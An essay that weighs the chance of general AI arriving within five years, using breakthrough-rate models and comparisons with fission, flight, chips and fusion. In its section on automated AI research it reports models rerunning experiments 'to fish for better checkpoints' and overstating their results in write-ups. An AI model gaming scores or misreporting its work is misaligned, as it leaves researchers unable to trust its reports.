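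In the simplest model, breakthroughs are random events that come at a constant average rate. If λ is the average number a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If one comes every four years on average, λ is 0.25. Over five years, λ*t* is then 1.25, so the chance of none is e^(−1.25), or 29%, and the chance of at least one is 71%.

General AI may need several breakthroughs, each of which has to come before work on the next can start. The total wait for *k* of them then follows an Erlang distribution, which takes its name from a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. The chance of getting all *k* within *t* years is 1 minus the chance of getting fewer than *k*:

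*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)!]

With two missing breakthroughs, the sum in brackets is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. Multiplying this by 0.287 gives 0.64, which leaves a 36% chance that both come within five years. The table shows the results for other numbers of breakthroughs and other rates.

| Average gap between breakthroughs | 1 missing | 2 missing | 3 missing | 4 missing |
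|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| 4 years | 71% | 36% | 13% | 4% |
| 7 years | 51% | 16% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 14 years | 30% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

A gap of four years roughly fits Freethink's list of four breakthroughs since 2012, two of which were new training methods. Under the working definition, only two breakthroughs occurred in those 14 years, or one every seven years. This overstates the rate because the count starts in the year of a breakthrough. Excluding that first one leaves only the transformer, which suggests one every 14 years.

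At the slowest of these rates, a single missing breakthrough has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. The rarity of breakthroughs therefore can't by itself bring a forecast close to zero, but a need for several can. If four are missing, the last will probably arrive well after 2031 at every rate except the fastest.

The model also assumes that researchers must make the breakthroughs in order. If different teams could look for all of them at once, and each breakthrough took four years on average, the chance of having them all within five years would be 71% for one, 51% for two, 36% for three and 26% for four. AI's history partly supports the assumption of a fixed order, since reasoning training needed a language model that could already write plausible reasoning. But the gaps that Hassabis listed in January 2026, such as memory and long-term planning, look like problems that separate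 teams could work on at the same time.

### Forecasts that count insights

The Median Group, a research group, built an interactive forecasting model that assumes AI advances as people accumulate insights. The group defines an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. It models insights separately from computing power because computing power is expensive and finite. The group thinks careful use of computing power won't keep AI improving indefinitely unless computers themselves improve radically.

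The distinction is useful, but real insights don't always fit it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of computation, so it would have been a much smaller insight with less computing power. A count of insights also depends on how finely people divide them. Suppose one forecaster thinks general AI lacks two large ideas, which come every four years on average, and another thinks it lacks eight smaller ones, which come every year on average. Both expect to wait eight years, but the chance of finishing within five is 36% for the first forecaster and 13% for the second, because finishing early takes a much longer run of luck with eight ideas than with two.

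In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen suggests handling the unknown number of missing breakthroughs by averaging, starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions of different shapes. For example, a forecaster who thinks that one, two, three and four missing breakthroughs are equally likely, and that they come every four years on average, would average the figures in the table's second row and get 31%. Nearly three fifths of that comes from the possibility that only one is missing. The probability of an early date therefore depends mostly on how much weight a forecaster gives to that possibility, and one who is unsure of the number can't safely ignore it.

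In 2023 he gave general AI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He offered these numbers as little more than guesses. The simple model gives a similar early chance, 4–11% over twelve and a half years, if four or five ideas are missing and one arrives every seven years on average. He allowed that fewer might be missing, and wrote that the remaining ideas could be only a couple of decades away.

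The second step in his suggested model is to stretch or compress time according to how many people do original AI research. If the number doubled and discoveries came twice as fast, each calendar year would count as two, and a four-year gap would shrink to two years. Benson-Tilsen doubts that adding people speeds up discovery that much, because many of the newcomers scale up or vary existing ideas, and they tend to think alike. He also argues that extra people can barely speed up a sequence in which each insight depends on the previous one.

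### Nine years without a new architecture

Under the simple model, a long gap since the last breakthrough doesn't make another one overdue or suggest that breakthroughs have stopped. If we know that breakthroughs come every four years on average, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 71%, whether the last one came yesterday or in 2017.

Nobody knows the rate, though, and a long period without a breakthrough is evidence that it is low. A gamma distribution is convenient for describing this uncertainty because it works like an imaginary record of past events. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs are equivalent to a record of two breakthroughs in eight years. The average rate is still one every four years, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The chance of no breakthrough in the next five years is (8/13)², or 38%, so the chance of at least one is 62%.

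After four years without a breakthrough, the record becomes two breakthroughs in twelve years. The chance of none in the next five years rises to (12/17)², so the chance of at least one falls from 62% to 50%. After nine years without one, as many as have passed since the transformer, it falls to 40%. The chance falls proportionally more if general AI needs two breakthroughs. The chance of getting both within five years starts at 33%, then falls to 21% after four years without a breakthrough and 13% after nine.

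The size of the drop depends on how confident the forecaster already was in the rate. If the estimate rests on the equivalent of 20 breakthroughs in 80 years, the average rate is the same, but four years without a breakthrough lower the chance of at least one only from 70% to 69%. AI has had far fewer than 20 comparable breakthroughs, so a short record is more realistic, and the four years deserve some weight. But a forecaster who estimated the rate from the whole period up to 2026 has already counted those years and shouldn't lower the estimate for them again.

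These results moderately support premise 3. There is perhaps an even chance that a new architecture will arrive within five years, and two in succession are unlikely. But even a 30% or 40% chance of one is far too high to support a forecast of 1 in 1,000.

### Seven years from a paper to general AI

Bouchard's argument relies on how long a new design would take to develop, and Bouchard has called it "extremely unlikely" that one could become general AI within seven years. If that is right, the rate of breakthroughs hardly affects whether general AI arrives in the next five years.

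In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked readers to imagine hearing a forecast in 2018, when the best AI systems couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. The forecast was that within seven years, a design that then existed in little more than a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, pass doctoral exams in every field, and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes wrote that anyone would have called this extremely unlikely, but it happened. He thought about 50% was a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next design could go from obscure papers to general AI within seven years.

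Byrnes also thought the comparison understated how fast a new design could develop, because researchers now have far more computing power, better software and many specialists in running programs across thousands of chips. Another commenter replied that these resources were developed for current designs and might not suit a different one. Byrnes agreed that only some of them would carry over, but pointed out that tools built for "big data" and cloud computing in the early 2010s later helped deep learning. Bouchard accepted the point for tools that can run any kind of software, but doubted it for those designed specifically for neural networks.

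Bouchard mainly answered that the language-model example supports the opposite conclusion. Seven years had passed and general AI had not arrived. Most people who expected language models to get there thought they needed another two to seven years, so even by the optimists' estimate the process would take nine to fourteen. Other examples are slower still. AlexNet came about four decades after backpropagation was published. Yann LeCun, who published a research plan in 2022, said two years later that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more.

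The point about language models is a good one, because more than nine years after the transformer, no system clearly meets the definition of general AI used here. The most relevant case therefore already has a lead time well over five years. It is hard to tell how much of that time a successor would need, since developers of transformers spent much of it waiting for chips and money. At its recent pace, training compute for notable models grows roughly 19,000-fold in seven years. A team with a promising design in 2027 could use chips that already exist, whereas no amount of money in 2018 could have bought the training runs of 2025.

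Developers can put a breakthrough to use quickly when they already have the resources, as they did with reasoning training. Within three years of the first reports about OpenAI's reasoning project, its successors were solving famous open problems in mathematics. But reasoning training started from language models that developers had already pretrained. A new architecture would need its own pretraining, and engineers would have to relearn how to keep large runs from failing. Learning to scale the design would probably take longer than the training itself.

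Byrnes disagreed about LeCun's plan for another reason. He noted that nobody treated its publication in 2022 as a sign that general AI was near, so the time available for preparation should be counted from when a new approach begins to impress people. He would expect general AI within two years of that point. This is a fair point about how much warning people will get, but it doesn't make general AI arrive any sooner, because counting from a later date shortens *L* and lengthens *A* by the same amount.

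When Byrnes pressed for the evidence behind "extremely unlikely", Bouchard said it was an intuition from watching progress in AI and other fields. Such intuitions can quickly become outdated. In the same exchange, Bouchard cited the best systems' scores of under 30% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to show how far AI fell short of people, but the best competition entry has since passed 90%. Bouchard also argued that researchers with unusual ideas struggle to get funding. That is a better reason to expect delay, although investors have since backed LeCun's company.

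The next table shows how much the lead time matters if breakthroughs come every four years. Each year of lead time leaves one less year for breakthroughs to happen.

| Lead time after the last breakthrough | 1 missing | 2 missing | 3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 years | 53% | 17% | 4% |
| 3 years | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 years | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 5 years or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

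Nobody knows the lead time from a breakthrough to general AI either. Suppose general AI has the same chance of arriving each year after the breakthrough, with a median lead time of seven years, as Byrnes suggested. If one breakthrough is missing, the chance that it comes and leads to general AI within five years is about 18%. With a median lead time of three years, the chance is about 34%. Both figures are slightly too high, because assuming the same chance each year allows some lead times of only a few months. To get below 1 in 1,000 with one breakthrough missing, someone would have to give a lead time of four years or less a chance of under about 1 in 200, which is more confidence than an intuition can justify.

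### The tenth component

Ruthenis didn't expect general AI to need many breakthroughs, or to take much longer once they came. In his 2023 exchange with a reader, he compared it to a technology that needs ten components, nine of which people have worked out one by one. He suggested that a lack of progress on the tenth doesn't by itself make the technology seem far away. He put general AI less than ten years away, barring heavy regulation or a disaster such as nuclear war.

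Ruthenis also thought that progress on the other nine had made the tenth easier. Researchers might once have needed a full theory of thinking to build a general AI. With deep learning, someone might only need to make a small change to a transformer by intuition and then train it.

His reader objected that the difficulty of the earlier components may be a poor guide to the difficulty of the last, and that the last might turn out to be several components. Either objection could undo most of the optimism. If the tenth component requires three breakthroughs that must come in order, the chance of completing it within five years falls from 71% to 13%, not counting lead time.

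The analogy does show why a lack of visible progress on the missing idea is weak evidence about the total wait. Until the last component arrives, a technology with nine working components can look as useless for its intended purpose as a technology with two. But nobody has a list of the components of general AI, and Ruthenis's main evidence that so few were missing was that GPT-4 seemed to be almost there. Learning from experience and retaining what was learned could be a single component, or it could require one idea for choosing what to keep and another for updating the weights without damage.

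### What happens when AI looks for the idea

These calculations all take their rate from a period when people did nearly all the research, but AI systems now do a growing share. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on a July 2025 workshop about whether this leads to fully automated research or only extends the software tools that researchers have always used. In 2026, several groups tested how well AI can do the parts of research that a breakthrough would need.

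The most direct test is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models were asked to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published, which neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time, the code for a strong existing method and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the programs, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

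Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Sol's method also slowed training, and after adjusting for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups overstated how new and effective their methods were.

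Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the published method during training. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. This suggests that AI still has trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, which matters for how long a breakthrough would take to put to use as well as for how soon it is found. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a test by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, in which researchers graded and rejected papers that AI agents had written on the researchers' own questions.

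Owen and Bye tested only one method, a training method. If models can't yet invent a useful training method, they are unlikely to be inventing successors to the transformer, which is harder. But the two models that had never seen the answer were already weaker than the best available models when the results came out, and Owen and Bye say that models a year older would have done far worse.

### Better experiments without new ideas

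In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting text for pretraining, and gave each to models and to at least two human experts. The human or model described experiments in words, and the same separate AI system always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip.

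The measure of skill was how much chip time a researcher, human or AI, needed to reach a given score. A model that needs 10 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one thirtieth as much as an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

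The quality of the final results didn't start improving faster. Measured against the best expert's result, it doubled about every 15 months throughout. The multiplier doesn't count improvement beyond the expert's best score, so the two measures can diverge if models reach good results sooner without getting much further by the end. Models also had an unusually clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be chance with so few tasks. A researcher looking for a new way of learning rarely has a reliable score to improve.

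Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model judge how original the work was. It sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining published parts, changing a published part, and inventing a part that didn't exist in the literature. It found no invented parts in these submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

None of the human experts' submissions counted as invented either, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI can refine designs but can't find new ones. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published parts and 8% changed one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the test can't show whether people are better at it. The transformer, made mostly of existing techniques, might not have scored well under this scheme either. If breakthroughs of that size come from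 combining and changing existing parts, they may not require the ability that AI lacked on this test.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing model for forecasting AI progress. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that progress could slow if further gains need new ideas, as the sceptics predict.

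### Faster refinement and the rate of breakthroughs

After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

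In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by about ten. Progress comes from more compute and better methods, and only the methods have sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise ninefold to triple the output, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

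If breakthroughs sped up as much as other methods, to three times the old rate, one would come every 16 months on average instead of every four years. The chance of getting four in succession within five years would rise from 4% to 52%, and the chance of getting at least one would be 98%. Premise 3 would then fail even if several breakthroughs are missing.

The evidence doesn't show that breakthroughs have sped up like this. METR measured progress mainly on well-defined tasks, where refinement works well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic in June described Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Anthropic also attributed only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction to people. Choosing directions is closer to what a breakthrough needs, but a company refining a successful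 design makes many such decisions without considering a different design.

Computing power may also limit the search. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a lack of compute would make extra labour useless, since labour has grown much faster than compute and progress has still sped up, but he doesn't think they rule out a later shortage. Some ideas may show their value only at a larger scale than anyone has tried, and small experiments couldn't confirm them, however many AI researchers worked on them. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

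AI is more likely to shorten the lead time. Turning a new design into a working system takes a huge amount of programming, testing and tuning, where the speed-up from AI is best documented. If AI cut the lead time from four years to two, the chance of general AI by the end of 2031 with one breakthrough missing would rise from 22% to 53%, even if the rate of breakthroughs stayed at one every four years. The failures Owen and Bye found are a reason to expect a smaller cut for now, since their models struggled to make a known idea work.

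OpenAI has suggested that AI may soon help with the ideas too. Pachocki wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably start arriving in quick succession as soon as 2027, as advances in mathematics had. He reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's code had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

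The comparison with mathematics is encouraging for ideas that people can test with little computing. A computer can check a proof soon after a model writes it, so a model can try thousands of problems and keep the few successes. Testing a pretraining idea requires training a network, sometimes a very large one. AI could therefore produce many good refinements in 2027 without producing a new architecture. However, OpenAI has far more computing power than the groups that tested AI's inventiveness this year, so it can try candidate designs at sizes where an advantage like the transformer's would show.

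## What the histories of other technologies suggest

AI has had so few design breakthroughs that any estimate of their rate or lead time rests on two or three cases. Other technologies provide many more, but a forecaster has to decide which of them resemble general AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because an event belongs to many groups and its estimated probability depends on which one is used. An insurer pricing cover for a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons could use the death rate of smokers, of runners or of 60-year-olds. Too few people belong to all three groups to calculate a reliable rate for that combination.

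People have compared general AI to nuclear energy, computer chips and fusion power. Nuclear energy depended on a scientific discovery, and if general AI does too, the lack of one is strong evidence against near-term general AI. If general AI can instead come from accumulated improvements, as progress in computer chips did, the trend in those improvements is a better guide to when it will arrive. Fusion power shows that a field can seem to have everything it needs and still be decades late.

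### Nuclear fission

In the early 1930s physicists knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy, but their main way of releasing it was to fire protons and other positively charged particles at the nuclei. Nuclei repel these particles, so only about one in a million hit a nucleus directly, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the hope of practical atomic power "moonshine". Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

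They were right about that method. But neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* (1967) that he was walking through London, thinking over Rutherford's remark, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, those could split two more nuclei, and so on. Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, so other physicists had little reason to treat the idea as a breakthrough.

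Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in uranium in December 1938 (Department of Energy, *Timeline of Events*). Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor just under four years later, on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb test followed on 16 July 1945, about six years and seven months after the discovery (American Institute of Physics, *Nuclear energy chronology*).

Someone who argued in December 1937 that a nuclear reactor was more than five years away, because there had been no breakthrough, would have been wrong. The same forecast about an atomic bomb would have been right by more than two years. By July 1940, five years before the bomb, fission had been public knowledge for well over a year, so the argument no longer applied.

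The bomb's lead time was slightly shorter than the seven years Bouchard considers too few for general AI. The bomb also required the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Grace notes that by the time anyone understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. A new AI design could be in a similar position, because companies already spend more on AI every year than the Manhattan Project cost. But physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release before they built one, and nobody can make an equivalent calculation for a new way of learning.

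### Powered flight and computer chips

In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb published *Is the Airship Coming?*, which makes an argument against flying machines that closely resembles premise 1. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. Newcomb concluded that a machine able to carry a man "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

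The geometry is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed. A machine twice the size can therefore support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if its engine is light enough. Engines were getting lighter quickly. The engineer Octave Chanute told an audience in Chicago that month that the weight of the lightest steam engines had fallen from 60 to 10 pounds per horsepower in fifteen years.

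Chanute was introducing Wilbur Wright, who divided the problem of flight into wings, power and control. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) judged that builders had largely solved the first two. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground nearly eight years earlier, but nobody could balance or steer it. He said the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved control.

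Only weeks before, Wilbur Wright had been so discouraged by his gliders that he thought flight was decades away. His list of the remaining problems was a much better guide to how close flight was, although he was too optimistic about wings. He and his brother Orville then built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how they traced their gliders' poor lift partly to a number in the standard formula, which engineers had trusted for almost 150 years. The brothers flew in December 1903, two months after a New York Times editorial, quoted by IFLScience, suggested that a working machine might take one to ten million years.

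In December 1898, five years before the Wright brothers' first flight, an observer would have seen promising gliders, lighter engines and no adequate means of control. The observer could fairly have said that there had been no breakthrough yet, but that would have been a poor guide to when flight would come. It is less clear that flight came purely from accumulated improvements. The brothers' method of balancing, which twisted the wings so that each side met the air at a different angle, was a new idea, and they first tested it on a full-sized machine in 1900. If it counts as the missing breakthrough, the first flight came three years later and a practical aeroplane five years later, and Newcomb's mistake was to misjudge how large the missing advance was.

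Observers were also slow to notice the Wrights' progress. By October 1905 the brothers could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, yet American Heritage describes them as still unknown to the press and the public. In May 1908, after they had made some semi-public flights, Scientific American was still assuring readers that there could be no further doubt of their claims, according to a chronology from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

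Computer chips are a purer case of progress through accumulated improvements. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Intel's first processor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would have brought that to a billion in about 2009, and Intel sold a processor with more than a billion in 2006. This growth did not require replacing the silicon transistor. Davidson used an estimate that the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, or by half about every 21 months.

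Chips reached a billion transistors without the new kind of device that an observer in 2001 might have insisted was necessary. But transistor count directly measured progress toward that goal. Nobody knows what score on any AI index corresponds to general AI, so even a steady trend doesn't tell us when it will arrive. Chips also owed their long improvement to an earlier breakthrough, the transistor of 1947. People who expect refinement to be enough think the transformer may play the same role in AI.

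### Fusion power and driverless cars

Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. By 1952 physicists understood the reaction well enough to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1968 Soviet researchers reported excellent results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic container, which most of the field then adopted. The standard measure of progress is the product of density, temperature and confinement time, and it doubled roughly every two years over the next thirty years.

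That is about as fast as chips improved, but it didn't produce a power station. The next step needed a much larger machine, ITER, which its builders planned to switch on in 2016 and now expect to start in 2034. In December 2022 an American laboratory delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet with lasers and got 3.15 megajoules out, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion has had the physics, a breakthrough in design and decades of rapid measured progress, and it still supplies no electricity to the public.

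Driverless cars were late by years rather than decades. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use one within five years. In October 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel. Waymo, which took over Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Google and then Waymo spent most of those five years teaching the cars to handle unusual situations and proving that they were safe.

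Proving safety is slow because serious failures are rare. In the United States, road crashes kill about one person for every 100 million miles driven. A tester who relied only on deaths would need about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that a car is at least that safe, because at the average rate the chance of no deaths over that distance is e^(−3), or roughly 5%. A car that drives well for a thousand miles looks finished, but the tester has learned almost nothing about the most serious failures. General AI might face the same delay in medicine or engineering, where a mistake can kill, but probably not in work that somebody can easily check before using it.

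### What observers saw five years before

The table takes each success date as given and asks what an informed person could have known five years earlier.

| Success | Five years earlier | Was "no breakthrough yet" a good reason to expect a longer wait? |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor, 1942 | Fission undiscovered | No |
| First atomic bomb, 1945 | Fission known, small research programmes | It no longer applied |
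| Powered flight, 1903 | Gliders and lighter engines, but poor control | No |
| Billion-transistor chip, 2006 | Steady doubling of an existing design | No |
| Public driverless taxis, 2020 | A successful demonstration | No, and nor did the demonstration mean that a service was close |
| Fusion power, not yet achieved | – | The wait continued even after a breakthrough |

In four of the five successes, someone could have truthfully said that the decisive breakthrough had not happened, or that nobody could see one coming, and success still came within five years. The lack of a breakthrough can still be some evidence against near-term success, because looking back five years from successes leaves out the times when people saw no breakthrough and success really was far away, as with flight throughout most of the nineteenth century. If observers saw no breakthrough in every case where success was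 distant and in four of the five where it was near, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8, but six hand-picked rows can't support a number that exact.

The causes of delay are more informative than the labels. A fusion researcher may wait decades for the next machine, and a machine that almost works earns nothing. The Wrights could test a new wing shape in an afternoon. AI is much closer to flight in speed and funding, because a large training run takes months and an imperfect model still brings in money to pay for the next. AI's need for reliability makes it more like driverless cars, which fits Epoch AI's finding that all of the models' work would have gone back for revision. Neither similarity shows whether an idea is missing. Quick attempts and early revenue do make it more likely that someone will find a missing idea soon, provided that people are trying different designs.

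Newcomb's forecast was wrong, but he was right to object to the argument that because we have seen many wonders, nothing is impossible, especially about "a wonder long sought and never found". His example was squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before they proved it impossible. General AI is different because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, just as birds showed that flight was. However, neither example indicates how long it takes people to build a machine that does the same.

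### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

A larger collection of cases avoids some of the bias in choosing famous stories. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for moments when a technology leapt ahead of its past trend. The researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for historical measurements, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

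They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump was 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of a hundred or more "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

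They found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends, and 39 of these were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a ceramic superconductor. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

Some of these jumps needed no new discovery at the time. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When they crossed in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. General AI could produce a similar jump even if its ability rises smoothly, because it may replace few workers when it can do 95% of a job and many once it can do all of it.

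Important inventions can also barely change a trend. The study found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and no such jump in computer chess. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the short trend in image recognition. The presence or absence of a jump is therefore poor evidence of whether a breakthrough has occurred.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample favours jumps, because its researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them, and it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or a 0.5% chance of one in a given trend over any five years. This figure isn't a base rate for general AI, because it averages over many centuries of slow change, while most of the jumps came after 1800, and because fast progress could lead to general AI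 without any jump.

The results also depend on how one draws the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that accelerates towards a limit, which fits the data better. Nearly every trend in the study tracks something people had already achieved to some degree, so the study can show how unevenly working technologies improve, but not how often a goal such as fusion power stays out of reach.

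Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Record temperatures for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic material of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Most physicists had thought existing theory ruled out superconductors that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but the 1987 material worked at over 90. If a new AI design had a similar effect, lead times from calmer periods would be a poor guide to the years after it.

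### A prior from four reference classes

Davidson's 2021 model counts each year since 1956 as an attempt at general AI and requires the probability of success in the first year as an input. He drew a limit or an estimate for that probability from each of four groups of technologies.

| Reference class | Basis | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 | Most |
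| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten transformative projects, with less than half a success expected in a decade | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Share solved in each year of research | About 1 in 170 | Least |

He settled on 1 in 300, with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and warned that reasonable people could differ from his individual figures by a factor of three or more. The list of past successes is biased because it leaves out fields that failed, and he tried to allow for this. AI has since changed how fast mathematicians resolve conjectures, so the last row applies only to the period before that change.

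If the first year's chance is 1 in *N* and *n* years have failed, the chance of success in the next *m* years is:

*P* = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this gives Davidson's 4.2% for general AI by 2036. Moving the starting point to December 2026 makes *n* 70, and the near-term window makes *m* 5, so the chance becomes 5 in 374, or 1.3%. Across his range for *N*, the chance varies from 0.5% to 2.9%. These figures don't reflect any of the abilities AI has gained since 1956, and the 1.3% estimate is still more than ten times Bouchard's 1 in 1,000.

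Davidson thought calendar years were too crude because some years contain far more research than others, so he also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as an attempt. This raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of training compute instead gave 15%. He combined the three versions, gave a 10% starting weight to the possibility that general AI can never be built, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

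The compute version has become outdated fastest. In his cautious scenario, the most expensive training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, and computation would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. That run would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute for the largest runs has grown 4.1 times a year, as is typical of notable models, developers passed that level about five and a half years after GPT-3 instead of sixteen.

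Faster growth in compute means more attempts in the next five years, but also more past failures. On Davidson's figures, compute grew by about 4,100 successive steps of 1% between 1956 and 2020. Growth of 4.1 times a year adds about 142 steps a year. Each step counts as an attempt in the model, so there would be roughly 4,900 failures by the end of 2026 and another 710 attempts by the end of 2031. Even someone who had expected success almost at once in 1956 would then put the chance of success in those five years at only 13% (710 in 5,610).

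A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a forum post explaining the method, calls the method useless because there was no clear first attempt whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson responds to this kind of criticism in his report, saying that the attempts need not be literal. He uses them as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort required, and argues that other ways would give similar results from the same inputs.

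The model's larger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out how close people have come to general AI, so its output would be the same if the best system of 2026 were far less capable. The model also includes no evidence about whether a new design is necessary. Davidson meant its output as a starting point for people who have such evidence.

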